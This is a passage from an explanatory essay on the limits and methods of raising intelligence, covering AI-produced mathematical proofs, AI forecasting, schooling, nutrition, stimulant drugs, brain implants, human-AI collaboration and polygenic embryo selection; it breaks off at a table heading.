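The comparison with music in the *Letter from Utopia* suggests that we may be missing whole kinds of value because we lack what Bostrom calls "the key sensibility". People with amusia know what they lack only because everyone else talks about it. If all humans had the condition, no one would feel that anything was missing. So our failure to notice a gap in our own faculties is hardly evidence that there is none.

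The analogy is less helpful for the letter's question about what other harmonies are already "in the air". Some things around us do exist beyond our senses, such as the ultraviolet patterns bees see on flowers and the electric fields sharks sense from their prey, but humans discovered both with instruments and can study them without having either sense. Music did not already exist in this way, because people who could hear had to make it. The first beings with a comparable new faculty would have nothing to enjoy with it until they had created an art of their own.

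Bostrom's companion paper on becoming posthuman adds an argument from numbers. Far more ways of living are open to beings with posthuman capacities than to beings with human ones, so Bostrom thinks it likely that the larger set contains some very great values that the smaller one does not. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley who have never seen the plains, forests and sea beyond the ridge. But the size of the set is weak evidence of its value. An ear that could pick up a thousand times as many sounds would mostly pick up more noise, and Bostrom himself accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible. The tribe also has a sage who has climbed the ridge and seen the view, while we have no such witness.

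A better reason to expect missing faculties is that we evolved the ones we have because they helped our ancestors reproduce, or as side effects of others that did. That process is unlikely to have produced every faculty worth having, but we can't infer from this how many are missing or what they would be like.

Bostrom also compares us to children, who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Every adult was once a child and can compare the two conditions, but nobody can yet make that comparison for faculties beyond the human range. An experiment on monkeys comes a little closer to it. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues reported injecting the gene for a missing light-sensitive pigment into the eyes of two adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth. About five months later, the monkeys could pick out coloured patterns that they had always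 failed to see.

An adult brain can therefore learn to use a sense that it never had in childhood. But the monkeys' brains already had circuits for comparing blue with yellow and may have reused them. Nobody knows whether the monkeys experienced new colours or only got better at telling the old ones apart. A faculty as complex as music would surely require more than the addition of one pigment.

### Evidence from mathematics done by machines

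Machines can now outperform every human in some fields. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argue from these cases that human ability is not a natural ceiling. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and much of AI's advantage could come from examining more positions. Mathematics is a better test, because hard problems often require new ideas. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved many problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis.

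One of these problems concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square grid. Both use every product that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Computer scientists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

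Anthropic released an AI-written proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n*-by-*n* grid is at least

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* × (log *n*)^(1/3))

for some positive constant *c*, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps rising as *n* grows, so the total eventually overtakes *n*², *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of *n*.

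*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that both proofs use an ingenious form of compression and then finish with diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation means constructing something that differs from every item on a list, as Georg Cantor did in 1891 to show that some infinities are larger than others. Neither proof used the elaborate programme of geometry and algebra that human researchers had developed to attack the problem. The two systems found similar routes, though they had also learned from much the same human mathematics. The proofs seem to combine old tools with a clever new step that nobody had found, though a brilliant person might have.

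A new algorithm for minimum spanning trees appeared the same week. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The best earlier method that did not rely on random choices was within a small factor of linear time (time proportional to the size of the network). That factor stays below five for any network that could exist, but theorists had tried for decades to remove it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method without it and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Aaronson reports that the three then checked the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. They had to understand it to do that, so the result is evidence of greater speed or skill in searching, but not of a kind of thought closed to humans.

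A third result, which looks stranger, is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released by OpenAI on 6 October among 372 mathematical results. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists normally use and called it "some alien craziness". At that point almost no human had understood any of the released proofs, although a computer had checked this one line by line.

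Part of the difficulty was bad writing. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and missing explanations, and when she asked an AI model to state two key claims clearly, it pieced them together from passages all over the paper. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and expected mathematicians to learn a lot "from the aliens". Many human inventions also seemed bizarre to the first people who read about them. The proof would be evidence of a difference in quality if capable mathematicians still could not see why it worked after studying it for years with all the help they wanted, but a few hours of confusion is not enough to show this.

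These results therefore favour speed over quality, if speed includes persistence and a memory for the whole literature. But they refute the idea that the best human minds had nearly reached the limit of what any mind could discover. The evidence for enhanced humans is indirect, because a computer's success does not show that a brain could do the same.

They also count against one of Deutsch's claims. He wrote that chatbots could become much better at imitating humans and still not be on a path to AI. Today's systems began with models trained to predict human text, and they now find proofs that humans could not. Deutsch could reply that a proof is not yet an explanation, and that machines remain much weaker where nobody can check the answer mechanically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) support the second point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they describe a "growing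 chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

### Tasks with little room above human performance

Two of those three researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had argued in April 2025 that a greater mind would have little advantage at many important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that human thought's main weakness is slowness, which matters in chess but not in most of life. They saw no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. This is the same argument as Einstein's pencil, and it has the same difficulty. A person who only defers to a chess program has not understood its move, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a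 human partner can hardly do better than defer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that some outcomes depend so much on chance that even a perfect mind would often be wrong, and that trained humans are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By November 2026, they and Bommasani expected AI to keep improving quickly, but still thought that the speed of society's transformation would depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

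Much of the limit on persuasion comes from the listener, who may have good reasons to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give little weight to tests in which people lose nothing by being persuaded. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, participants earned money for correct quiz answers, and an AI model was better than human persuaders at talking them into wrong ones. But the human persuaders, though they had a financial incentive to succeed, were not trained, and the participants had only small sums to lose, so the prediction remains largely untested.

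Forecasting is easier to analyse. Suppose that all the available evidence gives an event a probability *p*, and that a forecaster announces a probability *q*. A common penalty is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecast has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of narrow margin in mind.

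But the first part depends on what counts as available evidence. If a better mind notices a clue that everyone else has missed, and the clue divides these events into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mind's average penalty drops to 0.17, below what had looked like the minimum. The limit for human forecasters may therefore be partly a limit on what humans notice.

So far, machines have caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professionals and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The bots trailed by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the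 best humans on social and political questions, but judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thought that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions. He considered it an open question whether they could handle conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

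Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction implies a tie, but a tie would also occur if machines were on their way past the human level. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether the bots were levelling off. In July 2026 Scott Alexander called forecasting "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He wrote that if the bots stopped improving at the level of the best humans, there might be something special about that level, and he expected a decisive answer within two years.

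## How much do today's methods raise intelligence?

Today's methods of raising intelligence fall far short of whatever limits minds may have. The method with the best evidence is ordinary education. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people and concluded that an extra year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. They called education the most consistent, robust and durable method yet found for raising intelligence.

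### Schooling

Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison of graduates with early leavers would exaggerate what education does. The studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined avoid this in different ways, and the answer depends heavily on which way they chose:

| Comparison | People | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar early scores who spent different lengths of time in education | 52,000 | 63 | 1.2 points |
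| People whose schooling a new law extended, and people it did not affect | 457,000 | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,000 | 10 | 5.2 points |

The largest figure is the least informative about adults, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this type that followed the children into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

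The smallest figure may itself be too high. Early tests contain some error, so two people with the same early score can differ in real ability, and the abler one will tend to stay in education longer. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for this. A simple model shows how large the problem could be. Suppose education has no effect at all and intelligence stays stable between the two tests. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and *r* the true correlation between intelligence and years of education. The comparison will still show a gain, in standard deviations of IQ per standard deviation of education, of

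√*ρ* × *r* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ* × *r*²)

With *ρ* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.55, this comes to 0.13. If a standard deviation of education is 2.5 years, education would seem to add 0.8 IQ points a year even if it had no effect. With a more accurate test (*ρ* = 0.9), the false gain would be 0.4 points a year.

Changes in schooling laws provide stronger evidence. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with different areas making the change at different times. As Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) recount in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, researchers compared the scores of over 100,000 men at the start of military service and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school. The average gain in such studies is smaller, but it shows no sign of fading up to the age of 71. *Education, intelligence and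 Alzheimer's disease* reached a similar estimate, 0.16 standard deviations or 2.4 points a year, by using DNA variants associated with longer education as a kind of natural experiment. The weakness of this method is that many of those variants may affect intelligence directly.

At two points a year, twelve years of school would add 24 points, but nobody has established that the gains accumulate like this. The laws mainly affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school early, and later years may add less. Some evidence suggests that able children benefit as much as others. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that the effect of schooling did not depend on their polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. But a leading scientist has usually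 had twenty years of education already, and another year is unlikely to raise their intelligence much.

### Iodine and lead

Some of the largest gains on record come from preventing harm. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain growth, and American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924. In 2017, the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that iodised salt had raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that lacked iodine most. They inferred this from how the army sorted its recruits, since the air forces took men with higher test scores. The benefit depends on a serious shortage. When Sueppong Gowachirapant and colleagues gave iodine or a placebo to more than 800 mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, the two groups of children had similar scores at age five or six.

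Lead does most of its measured damage at low doses. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled studies of 1,333 children in 2005 and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise to 20 with a loss of only 1.9 more. Treatment after exposure seems to come too late. In a trial with 780 children, a drug lowered the lead in their blood but did not improve their scores. Adding iodine and removing lead offer nothing to people who grew up without iodine deficiency or lead exposure.

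### Stimulant drugs

Students and office workers take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil in the hope of thinking better. The measured effects in healthy people are small and uneven. A 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues found average benefits of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and no overall benefit for amphetamine. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points on an IQ scale, but it was measured on laboratory tests and lasts only as long as the drug does.

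Memory is the ability most likely to improve. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, methylphenidate and amphetamine help people recall material after a delay, perhaps because the brain stores it more firmly. An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, found some effect of methylphenidate on memory but none on attention or on executive function, the ability to plan and control one's own thinking. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found no effect on any of the abilities tested, although the drug improved people's sense of wellbeing. The paper suggests that the attention tests may have been too easy, since many volunteers had nearly perfect scores without the drug.

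Cognitive-enhancing drugs look less effective on harder tasks. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues asked 40 adults to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The easiest versions of this puzzle can be solved by repeatedly adding the item with the highest value for its weight, but harder versions require a systematic search. Each volunteer took methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

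The volunteers solved about half the puzzles, and the drugs did not significantly change that share. But on the drugs, they submitted knapsacks worth slightly less than on the placebo. They also worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones without it. On all three drugs, each move added less value, and the first full knapsack they tried was further from the best one. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the drugs had made people more motivated but less systematic.

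People who were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on each drug, while those below average on the placebo tended to be above average on the drugs. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this, because even if performance were pure luck, results on the two days would be unrelated rather than negatively related. However, the study was small, with 40 people, and tested only single doses at the high end of the normal range. Smaller or regular doses might work differently.

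This pattern matters because small gains are most valuable at the top. If a random tenth of a population gained 7.5 IQ points, the number of people above 160 would rise by about 60 per cent, because many more people score just below 160 than above it. A drug that helped weak performers and hampered strong ones would not have this effect.

### Brain stimulation and memory training

Some researchers pass a weak electric current through the scalp to change how readily neurons fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues found that a single session with a steady current had no reliable effect on cognition. Alternating current, which is meant to strengthen the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues combined 102 studies in 2023 and reported modest to moderate improvements in memory, attention and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But those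 studies included only 2,893 people, an average of 28 each. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller.

For a time, mental exercise seemed to be an easier way to raise intelligence. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues trained volunteers on the *n*-back task, in which a person follows a sequence of sounds or positions and reports whenever one matches the item *n* steps earlier. Volunteers who trained for up to 19 days improved more on reasoning puzzles than people who did not train, and the gains grew with more training. If this result were right, about three weeks of practice would have raised something close to general intelligence.

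However, the comparison group was given no task between the tests, so the trained volunteers may simply have tried harder or expected to do well. In 2013, Thomas Redick and colleagues gave a comparison group a different task to practise and found no benefit to reasoning from the training. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications in 2016 and found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks but produced no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic over practising something else. In 2019, Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined existing meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including video games, music and chess. The benefits for unrelated abilities were close to zero after they allowed for placebo effects and missing studies.

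### Why practice on one task rarely raises general intelligence

A college student known as S.F. made one of the largest gains measured on a mental test. At first he could repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, as most people can. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that he could repeat 79 after about 230 hours of practice over 20 months.

S.F. was a keen runner and had taught himself to hear the digits as running times. He heard 3492, for example, as three minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group of digits could not be a time, he often made it an age. He then arranged these groups into larger ones so that he could recall them in order. The initial groups never grew beyond three or four digits, which suggests that his immediate memory held no more than before. When the experimenters read him letters instead,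 his span fell back to about six.

Spearman's model shows why this was not a rise in general intelligence. If a treatment raised *g* by *d* standard deviations, the score on every test should rise by *d* times that test's loading on *g*. Adults' digit spans vary by little more than one digit either side of the average, so S.F. had gained about fifty standard deviations. A rise in *g* large enough to do that would have made him superhuman on every test. He had increased only the part of his score that was specific to digits.

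It is less clear whether schooling raises *g*. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question because most of the studies they analyzed reported single tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary had examined 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at 11 and a wider set of tests at about 70. The data best fit a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*. Some of those skills may be quite broad. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school teaches strategies that help with memory and reasoning, and that years of demanding work might also change the brain.

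None of this proves that *g* is fixed. If *g* reflects some property of the whole brain, such as how well its cells signal, practice at one task would not change it, but a treatment that improved that property could raise it. Iodine probably does something like this in a child who lacks it. If *g* only summarises many overlapping abilities, a treatment would have to improve most of them at once to raise it. Either way, showing a rise requires a range of tests that the person has not practised, so strong claims about any new treatment take a long time to check.

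The evidence is more encouraging for the special faculties in Bostrom's letter. A student with ordinary abilities went far beyond the normal human range in one narrow skill, without genetic changes or drugs. Memory competitors have since gone further, and one record holder recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study. But remembering digits is much simpler than composing music or proving theorems, and people who excel at those have usually practised for years already.

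### Brain implants

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, or sends signals into the brain. So far, companies have used such devices to make up for lost abilities. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, inserts fine electrode threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. Its first recipient, in January 2024, was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. Before the operation, Arbaugh worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. The implant lets him move a cursor by intending to move it.

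In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible, and that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far. The implant does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists a current trial for turning brain activity into words and a planned one for restoring some vision.

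Other companies want to reach healthy users and avoid surgery. Merge Labs raised about $250 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI described the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound, according to Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026). Subsense is developing nanoparticles that users would take through the nose. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, according to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

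The case for ultrasound is that electrodes record from so little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. Aleph has produced a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain through an intact skull, and it hopes to read thoughts from changes in blood flow. This method would cover more of the brain than electrodes do, but more slowly, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond fully when neurons fire. None of these companies has reported making a healthy person think better.

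Musk has justified Neuralink partly by saying that people "have a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow to keep up with thought. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) think he is mistaken about the source of the delay. They estimate that almost any human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

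To find out whether fingers are the limit, Zheng and Meister considered people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 12 bits a second, while hardly needing to move. They put the best results from implants at 90 characters a minute for imagined handwriting, or 1.5 bits a second, and 62 words a minute for attempted speech, about half the typist's speed. A better implant could help a paralysed person greatly, but they predict that in a healthy person it would carry only about as much information as a telephone call.

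Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as many as 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept such a limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nervous system. Every measurement in the list also depends on what people do, and Jiang (2026) concedes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that plans or meanings might flow faster inside the brain than behaviour reveals, and treats the question as open.

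Even so, a faster channel doesn't necessarily improve the thinking at either end. If a writer spends 90 per cent of the time deciding what to say and 10 per cent typing it, an interface that made typing instantaneous would raise output by only 11 per cent. The number of bits sent also doesn't measure the quality of the thinking. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys roughly five bits whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster.

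Jiang adds that a device that detects more brain activity will also detect words a person considered and rejected, so the person still has to choose which words to send. Prediction can speed this up, as when a phone suggests the next word, but it helps less as the person's own choices become the slowest step.

Sending information into the brain faces other obstacles. Jiang considers an implant that copies a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex to another person's. The pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes developed together over years, and the copied pattern would have to suit the second person's instead. Stimulation might shorten such training without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer. An implant that eased the limits on wiring within a single brain could improve thinking more than a faster link to a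 computer would, but nobody has built one.

### People working with AI

People can work closely with AI without an implant. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of them with AI systems far weaker than today's. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner, but when the AI was stronger, people tended to make its results worse because they overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. As AI has improved, it has become the stronger partner on more tasks.

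People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is a better reason for caution, because most claims that AI helps people think come from its users.

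Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether practising with AI improves what people can later do without it, in a study of nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey published in 2025. Students who could ask an ordinary chatbot for help scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems in mathematics than those who worked without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took without it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

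AI can also improve learning. In a trial that Gregory Kestin and colleagues published in 2025, 194 physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. The evidence for adults is more limited. In a 2026 study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with AI. Those with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the rest, and did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, though they may already have been keener to learn.

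These trials concern skills that people had not yet acquired, but one worrying study looked at existing skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a growth 28 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and changes in workload or patients could explain some of the fall.

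### When does a tool enlarge a mind?

Taking a tool away cannot be the only test of whether it has replaced part of someone's mind. Einstein would have done worse without his pencil, but few people would conclude that it had replaced part of his. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory. On this view, a trusted AI system that was always available might count as part of its user's mind. But Otto reasons with his notes, whereas a person who copies an AI's answer may not reason with it at all.

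Carter and Nielsen make a similar distinction in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). A computer can take over a task and return the answer, which they call cognitive outsourcing, or it can supply new ideas and operations that people absorb and then think with, as they do with words, maps and algebra. Their example of the second is a tool for designing typefaces, built on an AI model that had learned to describe any letter with 40 numbers. A user can adjust those numbers to make letters bolder and watch the effect. The model had learned from more than 50,000 fonts that thickening a letter should not fill in the space it encloses. A beginner can learn this principle by using the tool and later apply it without the tool.

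In 1948, Richard Feynman presented his diagrams for calculating how light and matter interact, and most of his audience could not follow them. Julian Schwinger's algebra was mathematically equivalent to the diagrams and looked more familiar. Within a few years, though, many physicists were using the diagrams because they made the work so much easier. The diagrams probably would not have raised anyone's score on an IQ test, but they let physicists work through problems that had been too long to attempt.

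These cases give a practical test. A tool enlarges a mind if the person can build on what it provides, judge when it is wrong and contribute something the tool would not have produced alone. It replaces the mind, at least for that task, if the result would be just as good without the person. The same system can do either, and the Turkish students who received answers used the same underlying model as those who received hints.

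Carter and Nielsen hoped that AI would discover deep principles and present them in a form people could use, though they admitted that the tools of 2017 had barely begun to do so. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in autumn 2026 are a much better source of such principles. If mathematicians learn to solve their own problems with the proofs' strange constructions, rather than only citing the theorems and leaving the thinking to AI, then AI will have given human minds something like what Feynman gave physics.

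## How far could genetic selection and editing go?

Genetic methods work by choosing or changing the DNA from which a brain will grow, whereas schooling, drugs and AI systems act on a brain that already exists. In twin studies, genetic differences account for about half of the variation in general intelligence between people, so there is a lot of genetic variation to select or edit.

Parents can already buy a modest form of genetic selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) may have as many as ten embryos and want only one child. Clinics used to choose the embryo that looked healthiest, and later began testing for severe disorders such as cystic fibrosis. In 2021, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with the help of polygenic scores, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. According to Live Science (2026), Orchid, Herasight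 and Nucleus now sell this kind of selection too.

### How a polygenic score works

The thousands of DNA variants that affect intelligence each matter very slightly. To find them, researchers examine the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and check, at each place where people differ, whether those with more copies of one variant do better on cognitive tests. A polygenic score adds up the results for one person:

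score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2) and *w* is that variant's estimated effect. The effects are tiny. For height, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) puts them at 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy.

A genetic variant can be associated with high test scores without affecting the brain. Parents who carry variants that favour long education tend to pass them on to their children and also raise them in homes with many books. Some variants are also more common in regions or social classes where children get better schooling. A score built from such data partly measures family circumstances, and it may stop predicting well when circumstances change. Porneso gives the extreme example of a score for educational achievement based on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing today.

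Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. They share their parents and usually their home, and each receives a random half of each parent's DNA. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to be cleverer, family circumstances cannot explain it. This is also the comparison that matters to parents choosing an embryo, because whichever one they choose would grow up in the same family.

### How well scores predict differences between siblings

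*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (Wolfram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable published result. The researchers tested a new polygenic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Among unrelated people, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a test result 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. Between siblings, the figure was 0.36, about seven-eighths as large.

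The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck has a large influence on the results. Earlier research estimated that about 61 per cent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people. To estimate the link with ability itself, Wolfram and colleagues divided by the square root of that share:

0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456

A smaller sample of 736 pairs of American children gave a slightly lower figure, and the two samples combined gave 0.448. Correcting for the test's unreliability makes sense for embryos, because DNA affects lasting ability and not luck on the day of a test. But the result then depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test is.

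All the authors work for and own shares in Herasight, which sells the score. They did not disclose exactly how the company builds it. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, but the editors accepted it while acknowledging that nobody outside the company can verify the score's reported accuracy. Wolfram and colleagues also built a second score from public data, and its effect shrank about as little when they compared siblings. This supports their claim about family circumstances but does not confirm the accuracy of Herasight's score.

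Other researchers have found much greater shrinkage. Among fraternal twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, an older public score had an effect of 0.30 on adults' general ability when researchers compared unrelated people, but only 0.15 when they compared twins within pairs. In childhood and adolescence, too, little more than half of the effect remained within pairs. Much of the difference between the two estimates disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the family's social class.

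The two samples may give different results because UK Biobank volunteers are better educated than average. If their childhoods were also more alike, family circumstances would have inflated the comparison between strangers less. The adult twin estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.08. But the difference matters to a buyer, because if the Herasight score lost half its effect between siblings instead of an eighth, it would deliver little more than half the promised gain.

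### What parents could gain

Three quantities determine the expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score.

Scores vary less within a family than in the population. Under random mating, half of the genetic variation lies between families and half within them, so the standard deviation among a couple's embryos is √½, or 0.71, of the population's. The next quantity is *r*, the rise in ability for each standard deviation of the score, judged from differences between siblings. The last is the selection intensity *i*, which is how far above average the best of a batch should be, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. In IQ points,

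expected gain = *i* × √½ × *r* × 15

With *r* at 0.448, the best of ten embryos should exceed a randomly chosen one by 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.448 × 15, or about 7.3 points. For five embryos, the gain is 5.5 points. The worst of ten should be as far below average as the best is above it, so the expected gap between them is 14.6 points.

Nucleus advertises almost exactly that gap. In September 2026 the company announced a model that examines about seven million variants, and press reports in November repeated its figure of 14 points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives the exact number as 14.3 and explains that it is the expected difference between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Nucleus calculates that the gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. The company also says its model explains about 19 per cent of the cognitive variation in its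 family comparison. The square root of 0.19 is 0.44, and putting that into the formula gives Nucleus's figures to within a tenth of a point. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but a parent who reads "14 points" as the benefit to the child will expect twice the gain the company predicts.

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev is less optimistic. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in his newsletter The Infinitesimal, he starts with an estimate that the best possible score of this type could explain 14 per cent of the variation in test results through differences between siblings. This limits the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about six points. For comparison, he notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by eight points on average.

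| Estimate | *r* | Gain, best of five | Gain, best of ten | Gap between best and worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
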